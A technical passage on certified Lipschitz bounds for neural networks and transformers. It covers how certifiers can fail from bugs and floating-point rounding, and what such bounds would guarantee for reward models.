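- The optimizer itself can move along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that no update ever leaves it.

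Orthogonal layers also remove the looseness that misaligned layers cause in the product bound, because a square orthogonal matrix stretches every direction equally. The looseness from the activations remains.

ReLU is poorly suited to these restrictions. Network A computes |x|, but its layer norms multiply to 2, and scaling the weights to bring that product down to 1 leaves |x|/2. MaxMin, the activation that sorts pairs, allows weights of (1, −1)/√2 in both layers. The first layer gives x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the output layer combines them into |x|. Both layers have norm 1, so the bound is exact. Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks built from such sorting activations can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function without exceeding its constant. According to Brau and colleagues, ReLU can do the same in residual networks designed to have constant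 1, and the simplest example is −|x| = x − 2ReLU(x).

### Training for certified accuracy

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can certify only small radii if its margins are small, so the loss function has to reward large margins. One common method subtracts √2Lε from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, so that a low loss requires a margin large enough to certify a radius of ε. Another, GloRo, adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2Lε. A prediction is certified at radius ε exactly when its score is higher than the artificial class's.

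Training can also use local bounds. In 2021 Huang, Zhang and colleagues proposed removing from each weight matrix the rows and columns of neurons that stay constant near a training example, then computing the spectral norm of the remaining matrix. For network B near x = 1, this lowers the product bound from 2 to the true value of 1. The training procedure has to recompute the bound for each example, but it constrains the network less elsewhere.

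Researchers measure success by certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. This share is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper estimate. On CIFAR-10, the best empirical defence in Brau and colleagues' survey keeps 74 percent accuracy under attack, after training on 300 million generated images, but has no certificate. Brau and colleagues don't rank the constructions for networks with built-in bounds, because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget and target radius.

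More data also helps these networks. Generated images have raised certified accuracy by as much as 8 percent. Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percent. If that means percentage points, gaining 20 points would take 16 times as much data, and the trend can't continue for long because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

### Replacing attention and normalization

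Applying the same approach to transformers requires replacing the parts that have no useful Lipschitz constant. One option is to replace the attention score with the negative squared distance between a query and a key, $-\|x_iW_Q-x_jW_K\|^2$. Brau and colleagues call this form Lipschitz, with a bound that worsens as sequences get longer, but the constant can still be infinite when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are separate matrices.

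For example, if the tokens are the numbers 50, 30 and 20, with $W_Q=2$, $W_K=1$ and values equal to the tokens, the third token's query is 40. This is halfway between the keys 50 and 30, so those two tokens split nearly all the weight equally, and the third token's own key, 20, gets almost none. The derivative of the third output with respect to the third token is then 400. For tokens 2t + r, 2t − r and t, with t well above r, the derivative is about 4r², which grows without bound as r increases. Using the same matrix for queries and keys rules this out, because each token's query then equals its own key, so distant tokens can't outweigh it.

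LipsFormer, a 2023 design for vision transformers, scores tokens by the cosine of the angle between query and key, which can't grow with their length. It also replaces layer normalization with subtraction of the mean and gives each residual branch a learned weight. The cosine still requires dividing by a length, so the bound depends on a small constant ε in the denominator, as in layer normalization. According to Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, the official code sets ε to 0, which may leave the network without a finite bound.

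### Limiting the weights during training

Newhouse and colleagues went further than LipsFormer by limiting every weight matrix throughout training. They measure a vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, its ℓ2 length divided by the square root of its number of entries. The distance between two inputs is the largest RMS change in any one token. In this norm the factor √N disappears, because N outputs that all copy one token change no more than that token does. Altering every token by a small amount also counts as no larger a change than altering one token by that amount.

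A Lipschitz bound's value depends on the norm used. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, a reward model's linear head with ℓ2 length 1, about what Hong and colleagues measured, has constant 1 in the ℓ2 norm and 64 in the RMS norm.

The optimizer matters because the weights can be kept under a limit only if the size of each update is known. Muon, a recent optimizer, makes updates whose norm is at most the learning rate η. Suppose each step also shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − λη, which is ordinary weight decay. A matrix of norm w then has norm at most

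$$(1-\lambda\eta)\,w+\eta$$

after the step. This equals w at w = 1/λ, so a matrix that starts below 1/λ never exceeds it. For λ = 0.1 the limit is 10. The more common optimizer AdamW doesn't limit the norm of its updates in this way, so the same argument fails.

Weight decay shrinks all singular values equally. Newhouse and colleagues wanted to shrink only the large ones, without the slow calculation of finding each singular value. Their method, spectral soft cap, uses the fact that $WW^\top W$ has the same singular directions as W and the cubes of its singular values. The method replaces W first by $W-\alpha WW^\top W$ and then repeats the step with a plus sign, which changes every singular value σ to

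$$p_2(p_1(\sigma)),\qquad p_1(\sigma)=\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3,\qquad p_2(\sigma)=\sigma+\alpha\sigma^3 .$$

With α = 0.1, a singular value of 2 falls to about 1.37, a value of 1 falls to 0.973, and a value of 0.1 barely changes. Before each step, the software solves a fourth-degree equation for the smallest α that cancels the largest possible growth from the update. Newhouse and colleagues prove that this choice of α keeps the matrix's singular values under the cap.

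They also tried spectral hammer, a method for AdamW that resets only the largest singular value. It performed well but doesn't guarantee that all singular values stay under the cap, since one update can push several over it.

In a sweep of 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW did. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had the same accuracy, about 45 percent, but their bounds in the RMS norm were 15.2 and 7,618.8. The networks have 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, so these bounds are about 0.87 and 435 in the ℓ2 norm. The network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly under adversarial attack. However, 45 percent is low for CIFAR-10, and the comparison used attacks rather than certified radii.

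### Assembling a bound for the whole transformer

Newhouse and colleagues changed the transformer so that every part has a finite constant on bounded inputs. They removed layer normalization and averaged the residual branches as described above. For the activation function, they used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, divided by its largest slope, 1.1289. They also divided the scores inside the softmax by the query width d instead of √d, so two vectors of RMS size 1 can't have a score above 1.

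Computing the bound then takes two passes through the network. The first pass calculates a limit on the size of the tokens at every layer. Each embedding, the vector that represents an input token, has RMS size at most 1. An attention layer can enlarge a token by at most the product of the norms of its value and output matrices, because a weighted average is never larger than its largest member. An MLP can enlarge it by at most the product of its two weight norms. Each layer's output is averaged with its input, so their limits are averaged too.

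The second pass bounds the Lipschitz constant. If q, k and v are the largest RMS sizes of the queries, keys and values, the constant of the attention operation is at most

$$\max\big(1,\;v\,\max(q,k)\big)$$

when we add up the changes in queries, keys and values. All three depend on the same token, so their changes can add up to three times the change in the token. The network therefore multiplies the output of attention by 1/3. If the bound before a residual block is L and the layer inside has constant $L_\varphi$, the bound after it is $(1-\tfrac1n)L+\tfrac1nL\,L_\varphi$.

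When every weight norm and token size is at most 1, each layer has constant at most 1, so adding layers does not increase the bound. But doubling the four weight norms in an attention layer raises its constant from 1 to 16, and also doubling the size of the incoming tokens raises it to 64. Larger weights also enlarge the tokens that reach later layers, so the two effects compound.

The published formula for the MLP appears to contain a small error. It divides the constant by 1.1289, although the rescaled GELU already has a maximum slope of 1. The division is correct in the first pass, where it limits size, but not in the second. For a network with 12 MLPs, correcting the error would raise a bound near 10 by about 6 percent and a very large bound by at most a factor of about 4.

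### What the constrained transformers achieved

The first test was to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60 percent of characters correctly. Its loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a published baseline that was larger and trained for longer, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

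They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
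| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much worse than the baseline. Its loss is 5.05, against 3.28 for the baseline, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among 156 equally likely tokens instead of 27. The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training data, and its bound guarantees nothing in practice. Two different 32-bit floating-point numbers are at least about 10⁻⁴⁵ apart, and even for an input change that small, the bound allows the output to change by more than 10²⁰⁰.

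Most of the 264 orders of magnitude come from attention. With a cap of 16, an MLP has a constant of at most 256, and 24 averaged blocks with that constant would give a bound of about 4 × 10²⁵. The attention constant also contains the square of the token size, and the limit on that size grows with every layer.

The true constant may be far smaller. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model with the largest bound exceeded 160, far below the worst case the bound assumes. But this evidence comes only from a sample, and it concerns the size of activations, not their sensitivity. Newhouse and colleagues leave tighter methods such as LipSDP to future work.

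With spectral normalization, the weight norms exceeded the intended cap by about 10 percent, because the software ran only two steps of an approximate calculation. A valid bound therefore has to use the norms of the final weights rather than the cap.

The caps did make training more stable. The modified transformer diverged without them, but with them it trained without layer normalization or the other usual safeguards. Brau and colleagues judge that Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stable training than to certification. As of October 2026, they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because LipNeXt, a 2026 design in their survey, extends certified image classification to models with billions of parameters.

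That judgement concerns bounds built into the network. Randomized smoothing, which the survey also covers, works with any classifier, including a transformer. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the input many times and records how often the network outputs each label. Applying the inverse of the normal distribution function to a label's probability under this noise gives a function of the input with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant at most 1/s, however steep the original network is. But the certificate describes the noisy, averaged classifier instead of the original one, needs many runs of the network for each input, and holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

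## How a certified bound can fail in running code

The bounds in the previous sections are theorems about networks that compute with real numbers. In practice, a program computes the bound, and the network runs on particular hardware. The computed bound can be too low if the theorem is wrong, if the program approximates the bound from below instead of above, or if the calculation does not account for rounding errors. The bound can also be correct for a different network from the one in use.

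### Faulty proofs and faulty programs

Published proofs and algorithms sometimes contain errors. A counterexample exposed an error in the proof for LipSDP-Network, and a branching algorithm can omit a strip of inputs around each kink. Some errors only loosen the bound. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier papers gave the Lipschitz constants of softmax and the sigmoid as 1, when the correct values are 1/2 and 1/4. Bounds that used the old values were too large but still valid.

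A certifier's code is harder to check than the proof behind it. According to *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), the libraries behind most certifiers are too large and complex for standard program verifiers. A certifier also has to be sound for every network a user might supply, so checking it on one architecture doesn't show that it is sound on others.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three faults in the program released with GloRo, the training method that adds an artificial class. First, when the program looked for the runner-up to the winning class, it also skipped any class tied with the winner. If all scores were equal, it certified the prediction at any radius, although the slightest change to the input could alter that prediction. The second fault came from rounding,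 which gave networks with extremely small weights a Lipschitz constant of 0. The third was in the calculation of spectral norms.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Most programs compute a layer's spectral norm by power iteration. They start with a random vector b, repeatedly multiply it by $W^\top W$, and rescale it to length 1 each time. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wb is the estimate. But the spectral norm is the most that W stretches any unit vector, and b is only one unit vector. As *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) notes, the estimate is therefore too low until the iteration converges, and a product of such estimates isn't an upper bound.

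Gram iteration, which *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced, approaches the spectral norm from above. It works on the matrix itself:

$$M_0=W,\qquad M_{k+1}=M_k^\top M_k,\qquad \|W\|_2\le\|M_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. It's therefore never below the largest singular value. Each step squares every singular value, so the largest comes to dominate the sum.

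For example, suppose W has singular values 10 and 9, and the starting vector's component in the first singular direction is a tenth of its component in the second.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.01 | 13.45 |
| 1 | 9.02 | 11.34 |
| 3 | 9.04 | 10.11 |
| 5 | 9.08 | 10.0002 |

After five steps, the power iteration estimate of a layer's spectral norm is still 9 percent too low. If ten layers had the same error, the product of their estimates would be only 38 percent of the correct value. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that the value from Gram iteration is an upper bound at every step, so a program can stop after any step and still have a valid bound.

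Ten squarings would turn a singular value of 10 into 10¹⁰²⁴, which is too large for standard number formats, so programs rescale the matrix at each step and undo the rescaling at the end. Once the value has converged, rounding could push it slightly below the true norm, so a rigorous version has to track the rounding error and add it to the result.

The GloRo program computed norms by power iteration, with a rescaling step that added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length to avoid dividing by zero. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the vector's length before rescaling is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the added number. The program therefore computed a norm of about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, below the true value of 10⁻⁵. Tobler and colleagues exploited this error with an ordinary MNIST network by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's function essentially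 unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42 percent of test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

### Solver tolerances

LipSDP requires a matrix with no positive eigenvalue, but a numerical solver stops when the largest eigenvalue is close enough to zero. For network A, the exact solution is t = ρ = 1. If a solver returns 0.999999 for both, the matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.000002, and the bound √ρ is 0.9999995, slightly below the true constant of 1.

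The error is easy to repair for one hidden layer. If no eigenvalue exceeds δ and the multipliers are nonnegative, the left-hand side of the LipSDP inequality is at most $\delta(\|\Delta x\|^2+\|v\|^2)$ instead of 0. A ReLU layer's output changes by at most $\|W_1\|_2\|\Delta x\|$, so

$$L\le\sqrt{\rho+\delta\,(1+\|W_1\|_2^2)} .$$

For A this gives 1.0000025, which is valid. The program must still bound δ rigorously, for instance with exact fractions. In a deep network, the correction also includes the squared products of the layer norms, so it can be large. If the product is 10⁵, an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ adds about 100 to ρ, which would raise a bound of 10 to about 14.

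Mixed-integer solvers have tolerances too. They typically accept a gate as 0 if its value is below about 10⁻⁵. If a neuron's pre-activation can reach 1,000, LipMIP's constraint then allows it to be 0.01 while the solver treats the neuron as off. This only adds possibilities to the search for a maximum, so it can't make the answer too low. A rounding error during branch and bound can. The solver discards a case if its linear program is infeasible or gives a bound too low to matter, so an error in either result could discard the case that contains the steepest piece.

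A certificate can also be wrong because the user takes the wrong number from the solver's output. Solvers usually stop when the upper bound and the value of the best solution so far nearly agree, and they report that value as the optimum, but a certificate has to use the upper bound.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) cites earlier work by Zombori and others that exploited numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver to fool a verifier. By duality, any nonnegative multipliers for a linear program's inequalities give a valid upper bound on its optimum, even if they aren't the best ones. A short program can therefore recompute the bound for each case from the solver's multipliers in exact arithmetic, so the solver's rounding can't make the bound invalid.

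### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier for fully connected ReLU networks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a formal specification. Dafny checked that the Gram iteration never returns less than the spectral norm and that the resulting Lipschitz bounds are valid. It also checked that whenever the certifier approves a prediction, no input within the stated radius changes the predicted class. The certifier computes with exact fractions and finds square roots with Heron's method, which approaches the answer from above.

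The proof assumes some textbook facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. Users must also trust Dafny and its compiler and make sure they load the right weights. The specification covers only bias-free networks computed in real arithmetic.

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Radius | Time to compute bounds | Certified | Certified and correct |
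|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 0.3 | 17 min | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 0.25 | 20 min | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 19 h | 46.12% | 35.95% |

After this one-off calculation, each prediction takes about 8 milliseconds to certify. The certified percentages are at most 0.3 points below those from the unverified GloRo program on the same networks. The certifier uses the product bound, refined only in the last layer, and depends on GloRo training to keep that bound small, so it wouldn't give useful radii for most ordinary networks.

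### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a perfect certifier can be wrong about a network that rounds. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ it can represent only even integers. Consider

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2^{24})-2^{24},$$

which equals x for every x above −2²⁴ and has Lipschitz constant 1. In float32, the input 1 gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds down to 2²⁴. The next representable input above 1 gives 2. The output has changed about 17 million times as much as the input.

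Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, therefore doesn't look for a Lipschitz constant of the rounded network. His method keeps the constant L of the real-number network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. If $\hat m(x)$ is the computed margin at x, the certificate for radius ε requires

$$\hat m(x)-L\varepsilon-(E_{\mathrm{ctr}}+E_{\mathrm{ball}})>0 .$$

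$E_{\mathrm{ctr}}$ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and $E_{\mathrm{ball}}$ bounds it at every other input in the ball. The argument uses $E_{\mathrm{ctr}}$ to bound the real margin at x from the computed one, the Lipschitz constant to bound the real margin at another input, and $E_{\mathrm{ball}}$ to bound the computed margin at that input.

In the example, take f itself as the margin and let x = 10.25. The computed margin is 10, so the usual check certifies any radius below 10. But the input 0.75 is 9.5 away, and its computed margin is 0. Rounding changes the output by at most 1 at each input, so the corrected check is 10 − ε − 2 > 0, which certifies radii below 8. Every input within 8 of x has a computed margin of at least 2.

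For a deep ReLU network, Murray bounds the rounding error layer by layer. Leaving out biases and the tiny errors that occur near zero, the bound after layer ℓ is

$$D_\ell=\big(\|W_\ell\|_2+\kappa_\ell\,\|\,|W_\ell|\,\|_2\big)D_{\ell-1}+\kappa_\ell\,\|\,|W_\ell|\,\|_2\,r_{\ell-1}.$$

Here $r_{\ell-1}$ is the greatest possible length of the layer's input. When rounding errors are small, $\kappa_\ell$ is about (n + 1)u for a layer with n inputs, where u is the format's largest relative rounding error. The first term carries forward the errors from earlier layers, and the second adds the layer's own rounding error. The method also checks that no number can become too large for the format. The constant L may be global or local if it holds throughout the ball.

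### Counterexamples and the cost of the correction

Rounding errors can make a certified bound fail, even though such bounds are usually loose. Murray found 30 counterexamples for each of the three networks from the verified certifier. In each one, the certifier approved a prediction, but the float32 network gave a different class to an input within the certified radius. The radii were tiny, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around the ordinary test images at the standard radii found no counterexamples.

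An attacker who controls the weights can do much better. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost exactly cancel in real arithmetic, and biases don't affect the product bound, but in float32 the changes cause large rounding errors. The network was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. The search found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 counterexamples.

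The corrected check rejected all these false certificates. The table shows its effect on networks trained normally. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

| Dataset | Certified in real arithmetic | Certified in float32 | Certified in float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
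| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last column uses a second run of the network in float64, a 64-bit format, to measure the actual size of the numbers inside it. These measurements replace some of the worst-case assumptions, and the certificate stays sound. When the network itself runs in float64, the correction causes no loss.

CIFAR-10 loses much more than EMNIST even though the two networks have the same hidden layers. The allowance for rounding grows with the length of the input vector, while the Lipschitz term grows with the radius, and inputs are about 207 times as long as the radius for CIFAR-10 but about 35 times for EMNIST. The same problem would affect any certificate for small changes to long vectors, such as the embeddings in a language model.

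Murray also replaced exact fractions with float64 in the Gram iteration and tracked the rounding error, which cut the calculation for CIFAR-10 from many hours to 19.5 seconds. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no machine-checked proof. Murray developed much of the formal proof with AI tools. Rocq checks each step regardless of who or what wrote it, so the remaining risk in the proof lies in the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements, which Murray audited.

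### 16-bit formats

Large language models usually run in 16-bit formats, where the worst-case theory breaks down. When a layer adds up n products, the relative rounding error can reach $(1+u)^n-1$. For n = 4,096, a typical width in a large model, this gives:

| Format | u | Worst-case relative error |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 2⁻⁵³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| float32 | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.00024 |
| float16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 6.4 |
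| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 8.6 million |

In Murray's tests, the method certified nothing in float16. The danger in float16 is at least partly practical, since the counterexamples had radii of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in float32.

Actual errors are usually far below the worst case because rounding errors partly cancel. Many chips also multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in float32, which removes most of the error's growth with n. Murray leaves this kind of arithmetic to future work, so the existing certificates don't yet reflect the smaller error.

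### The analysed network and the deployed one

The order of additions also affects rounding. In float64, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of their additions and behave differently in a chosen environment. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded these networks' outputs. Murray's formula for rounding errors in a matrix product holds for any order of addition, although the machine-checked proof covers only one. It doesn't cover a change to a less precise format, or special hardware routines that combine several operations.

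The analysed network may also differ from the deployed one. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) explains that verifiers often analyse an exported copy of a model, and that the export can miss parts of the program that didn't run during the conversion. Differences in padding, attention masks or preprocessing can also leave a valid certificate covering the wrong calculation. A reward model takes its score from the final token, so a server that pads responses differently could read it from the wrong position.

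TorchLean addresses this by defining the network once, in the proof assistant Lean, and using that definition to run the network, differentiate it and check its bounds. Other programs can compute a certificate, but Lean checks it against the shared definition. The fast GPU routines are outside the proof, so users still have to trust them.

### Large reward models in low precision

Power iteration can underestimate a layer's norm. This would matter for a large reward model, because the product of layer norms is one of the few bounds anyone can compute at that scale. Gram iteration already solves this problem by bounding each norm from above. Solver tolerances matter much less, since semidefinite and mixed-integer programs can't handle a model that large. Errors in exporting or padding could affect a model of any size, and a shared definition of the network, like TorchLean's, would prevent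 many of them.

Rounding inside the network is the hardest problem to fix. Murray's theory doesn't cover residual connections or activation functions that introduce rounding error, and a transformer has both. Large activations can also cause the same loss of precision as the attacker's biases do. Newhouse and colleagues' unconstrained language model had an activation of 148,480. In bfloat16, numbers of that size are 1,024 apart, so adding less than 512 to that entry in a later layer would usually leave it unchanged.

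Rounding the final score does less damage. Between 4 and 8, bfloat16 numbers are 1/32 apart, and a margin of 1/32 corresponds to a predicted preference of only about 51 percent. Developers could run the reward model in float32, which would make rounding errors much smaller, but this would take more computation and still wouldn't provide a proof for a transformer. They could also score a sample of response pairs in both formats and count how often the preferred response changes, though this test might miss the unusual responses that a policy finds during training.

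## What a bound on a reward model would guarantee

Suppose we trust a certified bound L on a reward model's Lipschitz constant. We can then derive its consequences for rankings, predicted preferences and average scores in a few lines of algebra. These consequences all depend on how we measure the distance between two inputs, and no measure of distance between texts is fully satisfactory.

### Rankings and predicted preferences

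Let m be the margin by which one response outscores another. If one of the two inputs moves by a distance δ, its score changes by at most Lδ, so the ranking can't flip while Lδ is below m. If both inputs move by δ, the scores can approach each other from both sides, and 2Lδ has to stay below m. The certified radii are therefore

$$\frac{m}{L}\ \text{ if one response moves},\qquad \frac{m}{2L}\ \text{ if both move}.$$

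If L = 50 and two responses' rewards differ by 1.2, their ranking can't change when one input moves by less than 0.024, or when both move by less than 0.012 each. If L is a local bound, these distances also can't exceed the radius of the balls it covers.

The second formula can be needlessly conservative when the prompt changes, because the prompt is part of both inputs. For example, if r(x, y) = 50x + y, where the numbers x and y stand in for the prompt and the response, changing x moves both scores equally and never affects the ranking. The formula still certifies a radius of only 0.012 for a margin of 1.2. Bounding the margin directly as a function of x gives the correct Lipschitz constant, 0. Any method for bounding networks can do this, since the margin is the output of a larger network that contains two copies of the reward model.

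Training often compares more than two responses. The algorithm that Ono and colleagues use samples K responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each score. The result is the response's advantage, and its sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. If all K inputs move by δ, an advantage changes by at most

$$2\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)L\delta ,$$

so its sign is safe while its absolute value exceeds this number. For K = 2 the advantage is half the margin, and the condition becomes m > 2Lδ again.

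The bound also limits changes in the Bradley-Terry probability σ(m). The slope of σ is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is at most 1/4, so moving one response by δ changes the probability by at most Lδ/4. With L = 50 and δ = 0.01, the margin changes by at most 0.5 and the probability by at most 12.5 percentage points. Evaluating σ at the ends of the margin's possible range gives a tighter bound. If the margin starts at 1.2, where the probability is 77 percent, it stays between 0.7 and 1.7, so the probability stays between 67 and 85 percent.

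Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier's certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Likewise, if a reward model scores the worse response 1.2 higher than the better one, the bound guarantees that this wrong ranking holds within the same radii.

### Average scores under two policies

A policy produces a distribution of responses, so comparing two policies requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance treats each distribution as a pile of sand and measures the least average distance over which one must carry the sand to turn the first pile into the second. For policies π and π′,

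$$W(\pi,\pi')=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim\gamma}\,d(y,z),$$

where d is the distance between responses and γ ranges over all ways of drawing y and z together such that y has distribution π and z has distribution π′.

For any such γ, the difference between the average scores is the average of r(y) − r(z), which is at most L times the average of d(y, z). Choosing the best γ gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]\big|\le L\,W(\pi,\pi').$$

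By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, which Brau and colleagues state, W is the largest difference in averages that any function with constant 1 can produce. L times W is therefore the smallest multiple of W that bounds the difference for every reward function with constant L.

Knowing the range of a particular reward model's scores can give a tighter bound. Suppose one policy gives response A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, while another gives them 80 and 20 percent of the time. If A and B are a distance 3 apart, the Wasserstein distance W between the policies is 0.3, and for L = 50 their average scores can differ by at most 15. But if all scores lie between −5 and 5, moving 10 percent of the probability can't change the average by more than 1. The Wasserstein bound is better when a policy changes all its responses slightly. If each response moves by 0.01, the Wasserstein bound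 is 0.5, while the range of the scores only limits the change to 10.

Training usually penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, which measures how much the probabilities have changed. Pinsker's inequality limits the share of probability that can move to √(D/2) for a divergence of D. When D is 0.02, that share is 10 percent, so the average score can change by at most a tenth of its range, whatever L is. Once D reaches 2, the inequality no longer limits how much probability can move, and only a bound like LW can still be useful.

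The Wasserstein inequality also limits how much training can widen the average gap between the score and the true reward. If the true reward has Lipschitz constant L\*, the gap has constant at most L + L\*, so its average grows by at most (L + L\*)W. For L = 50, L\* = 10 and W = 0.01, this is 0.6. But L\* has to be assumed, because nobody has a formula for the true reward.

### The spread of the scores

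Rescaling the scores changes L and the margins by the same factor, so whether a bound of 50 is large depends on how far apart the scores are. Rescaling does change the predicted preferences, however. Dividing every score by 50 reduces a margin of 1.2 to 0.024, which lowers the predicted preference from 77 percent to about 51 percent.

A reward model with a larger Lipschitz constant can still be less sensitive relative to the spread of its scores. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for a set of generated images, with a standard deviation of 0.36 for the reward function Aesthetic Score and 1.05 for ImageReward. Suppose their Lipschitz constants were 2 and 4, respectively. Moving an image by 0.1 could then change its Aesthetic Score by up to 0.2, or 0.56 standard deviations, and its ImageReward score by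 up to 0.4, or 0.38 standard deviations.

The standard deviation should be computed from the scores of responses to the same prompt. Bradley-Terry training never compares responses to different prompts, so it leaves the average score for each prompt undetermined. If these averages differ a lot, pooling scores across prompts inflates the standard deviation and makes the Lipschitz constant look small by comparison, even when competing responses have similar scores.

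### Distance between hidden states

If we measure distance between hidden states $h$, the bound depends only on the linear head $w^\top h+b$, whose Lipschitz constant is $\|w\|$, the length of $w$. The certificate is exact because the shortest move of $h$ that reduces a margin of $m$ to zero has length $m/\|w\|$.

Hong and colleagues measured a length of about 1, so a margin of 1.2 certifies a radius of about 1.2. The hidden states had lengths of roughly 180 in a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 92 in a Llama model of similar size, so the radius is about 1 percent of the length of h. We can't tell which edits to the text stay within that radius, because that depends on the transformer, which the certificate doesn't cover.

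Ono and colleagues compute a "certified" radius for language reward models that concerns a different kind of change. They leave the text alone and ask how much the weights w could change before a response's advantage changes sign. The advantage is $w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average hidden state, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the radius is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|_2}.$$

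An advantage of 0.6 and a distance of 20 from the average hidden state give a radius of 0.03. The radius cannot exceed the length of w, because setting w to zero makes every advantage zero.

Ono and colleagues' training method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ and sets ε from the radii in the current batch. For ε = 0.015, the example above keeps half its weight. A response with Δⱼ below ε gets a negative weight, which reverses its update. The method had higher win rates than the alternatives in most of their tests. The radius is exact for changes to w. For changes to all the model's parameters, they have only a first-order approximation, which they found too computationally demanding for larger models.

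### Distance between token embeddings

Token embeddings are vectors of real numbers, so the usual norms and bounding methods apply, but only finitely many vectors are embeddings of actual tokens. A small ball around a response's embeddings may contain no other text, so a certificate for that ball would cover no other response that a policy could write. A ball large enough to include another response also contains infinitely many inputs that correspond to no text, and the reward model's slope may be steepest at one of those.

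Another problem with enclosing the possible edits in a box is that the box can contain texts that need more edits than we allow, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. Suppose an alphabet has three letters, a, b and c, with embeddings 0, 1 and 5, and we allow one replacement in "ab". The replacement could be in either position, so the box must allow everything from 0 to 5 in both. It therefore contains "cc", which differs from "ab" in two letters. In general, the box for a single replacement contains every text of the same length.

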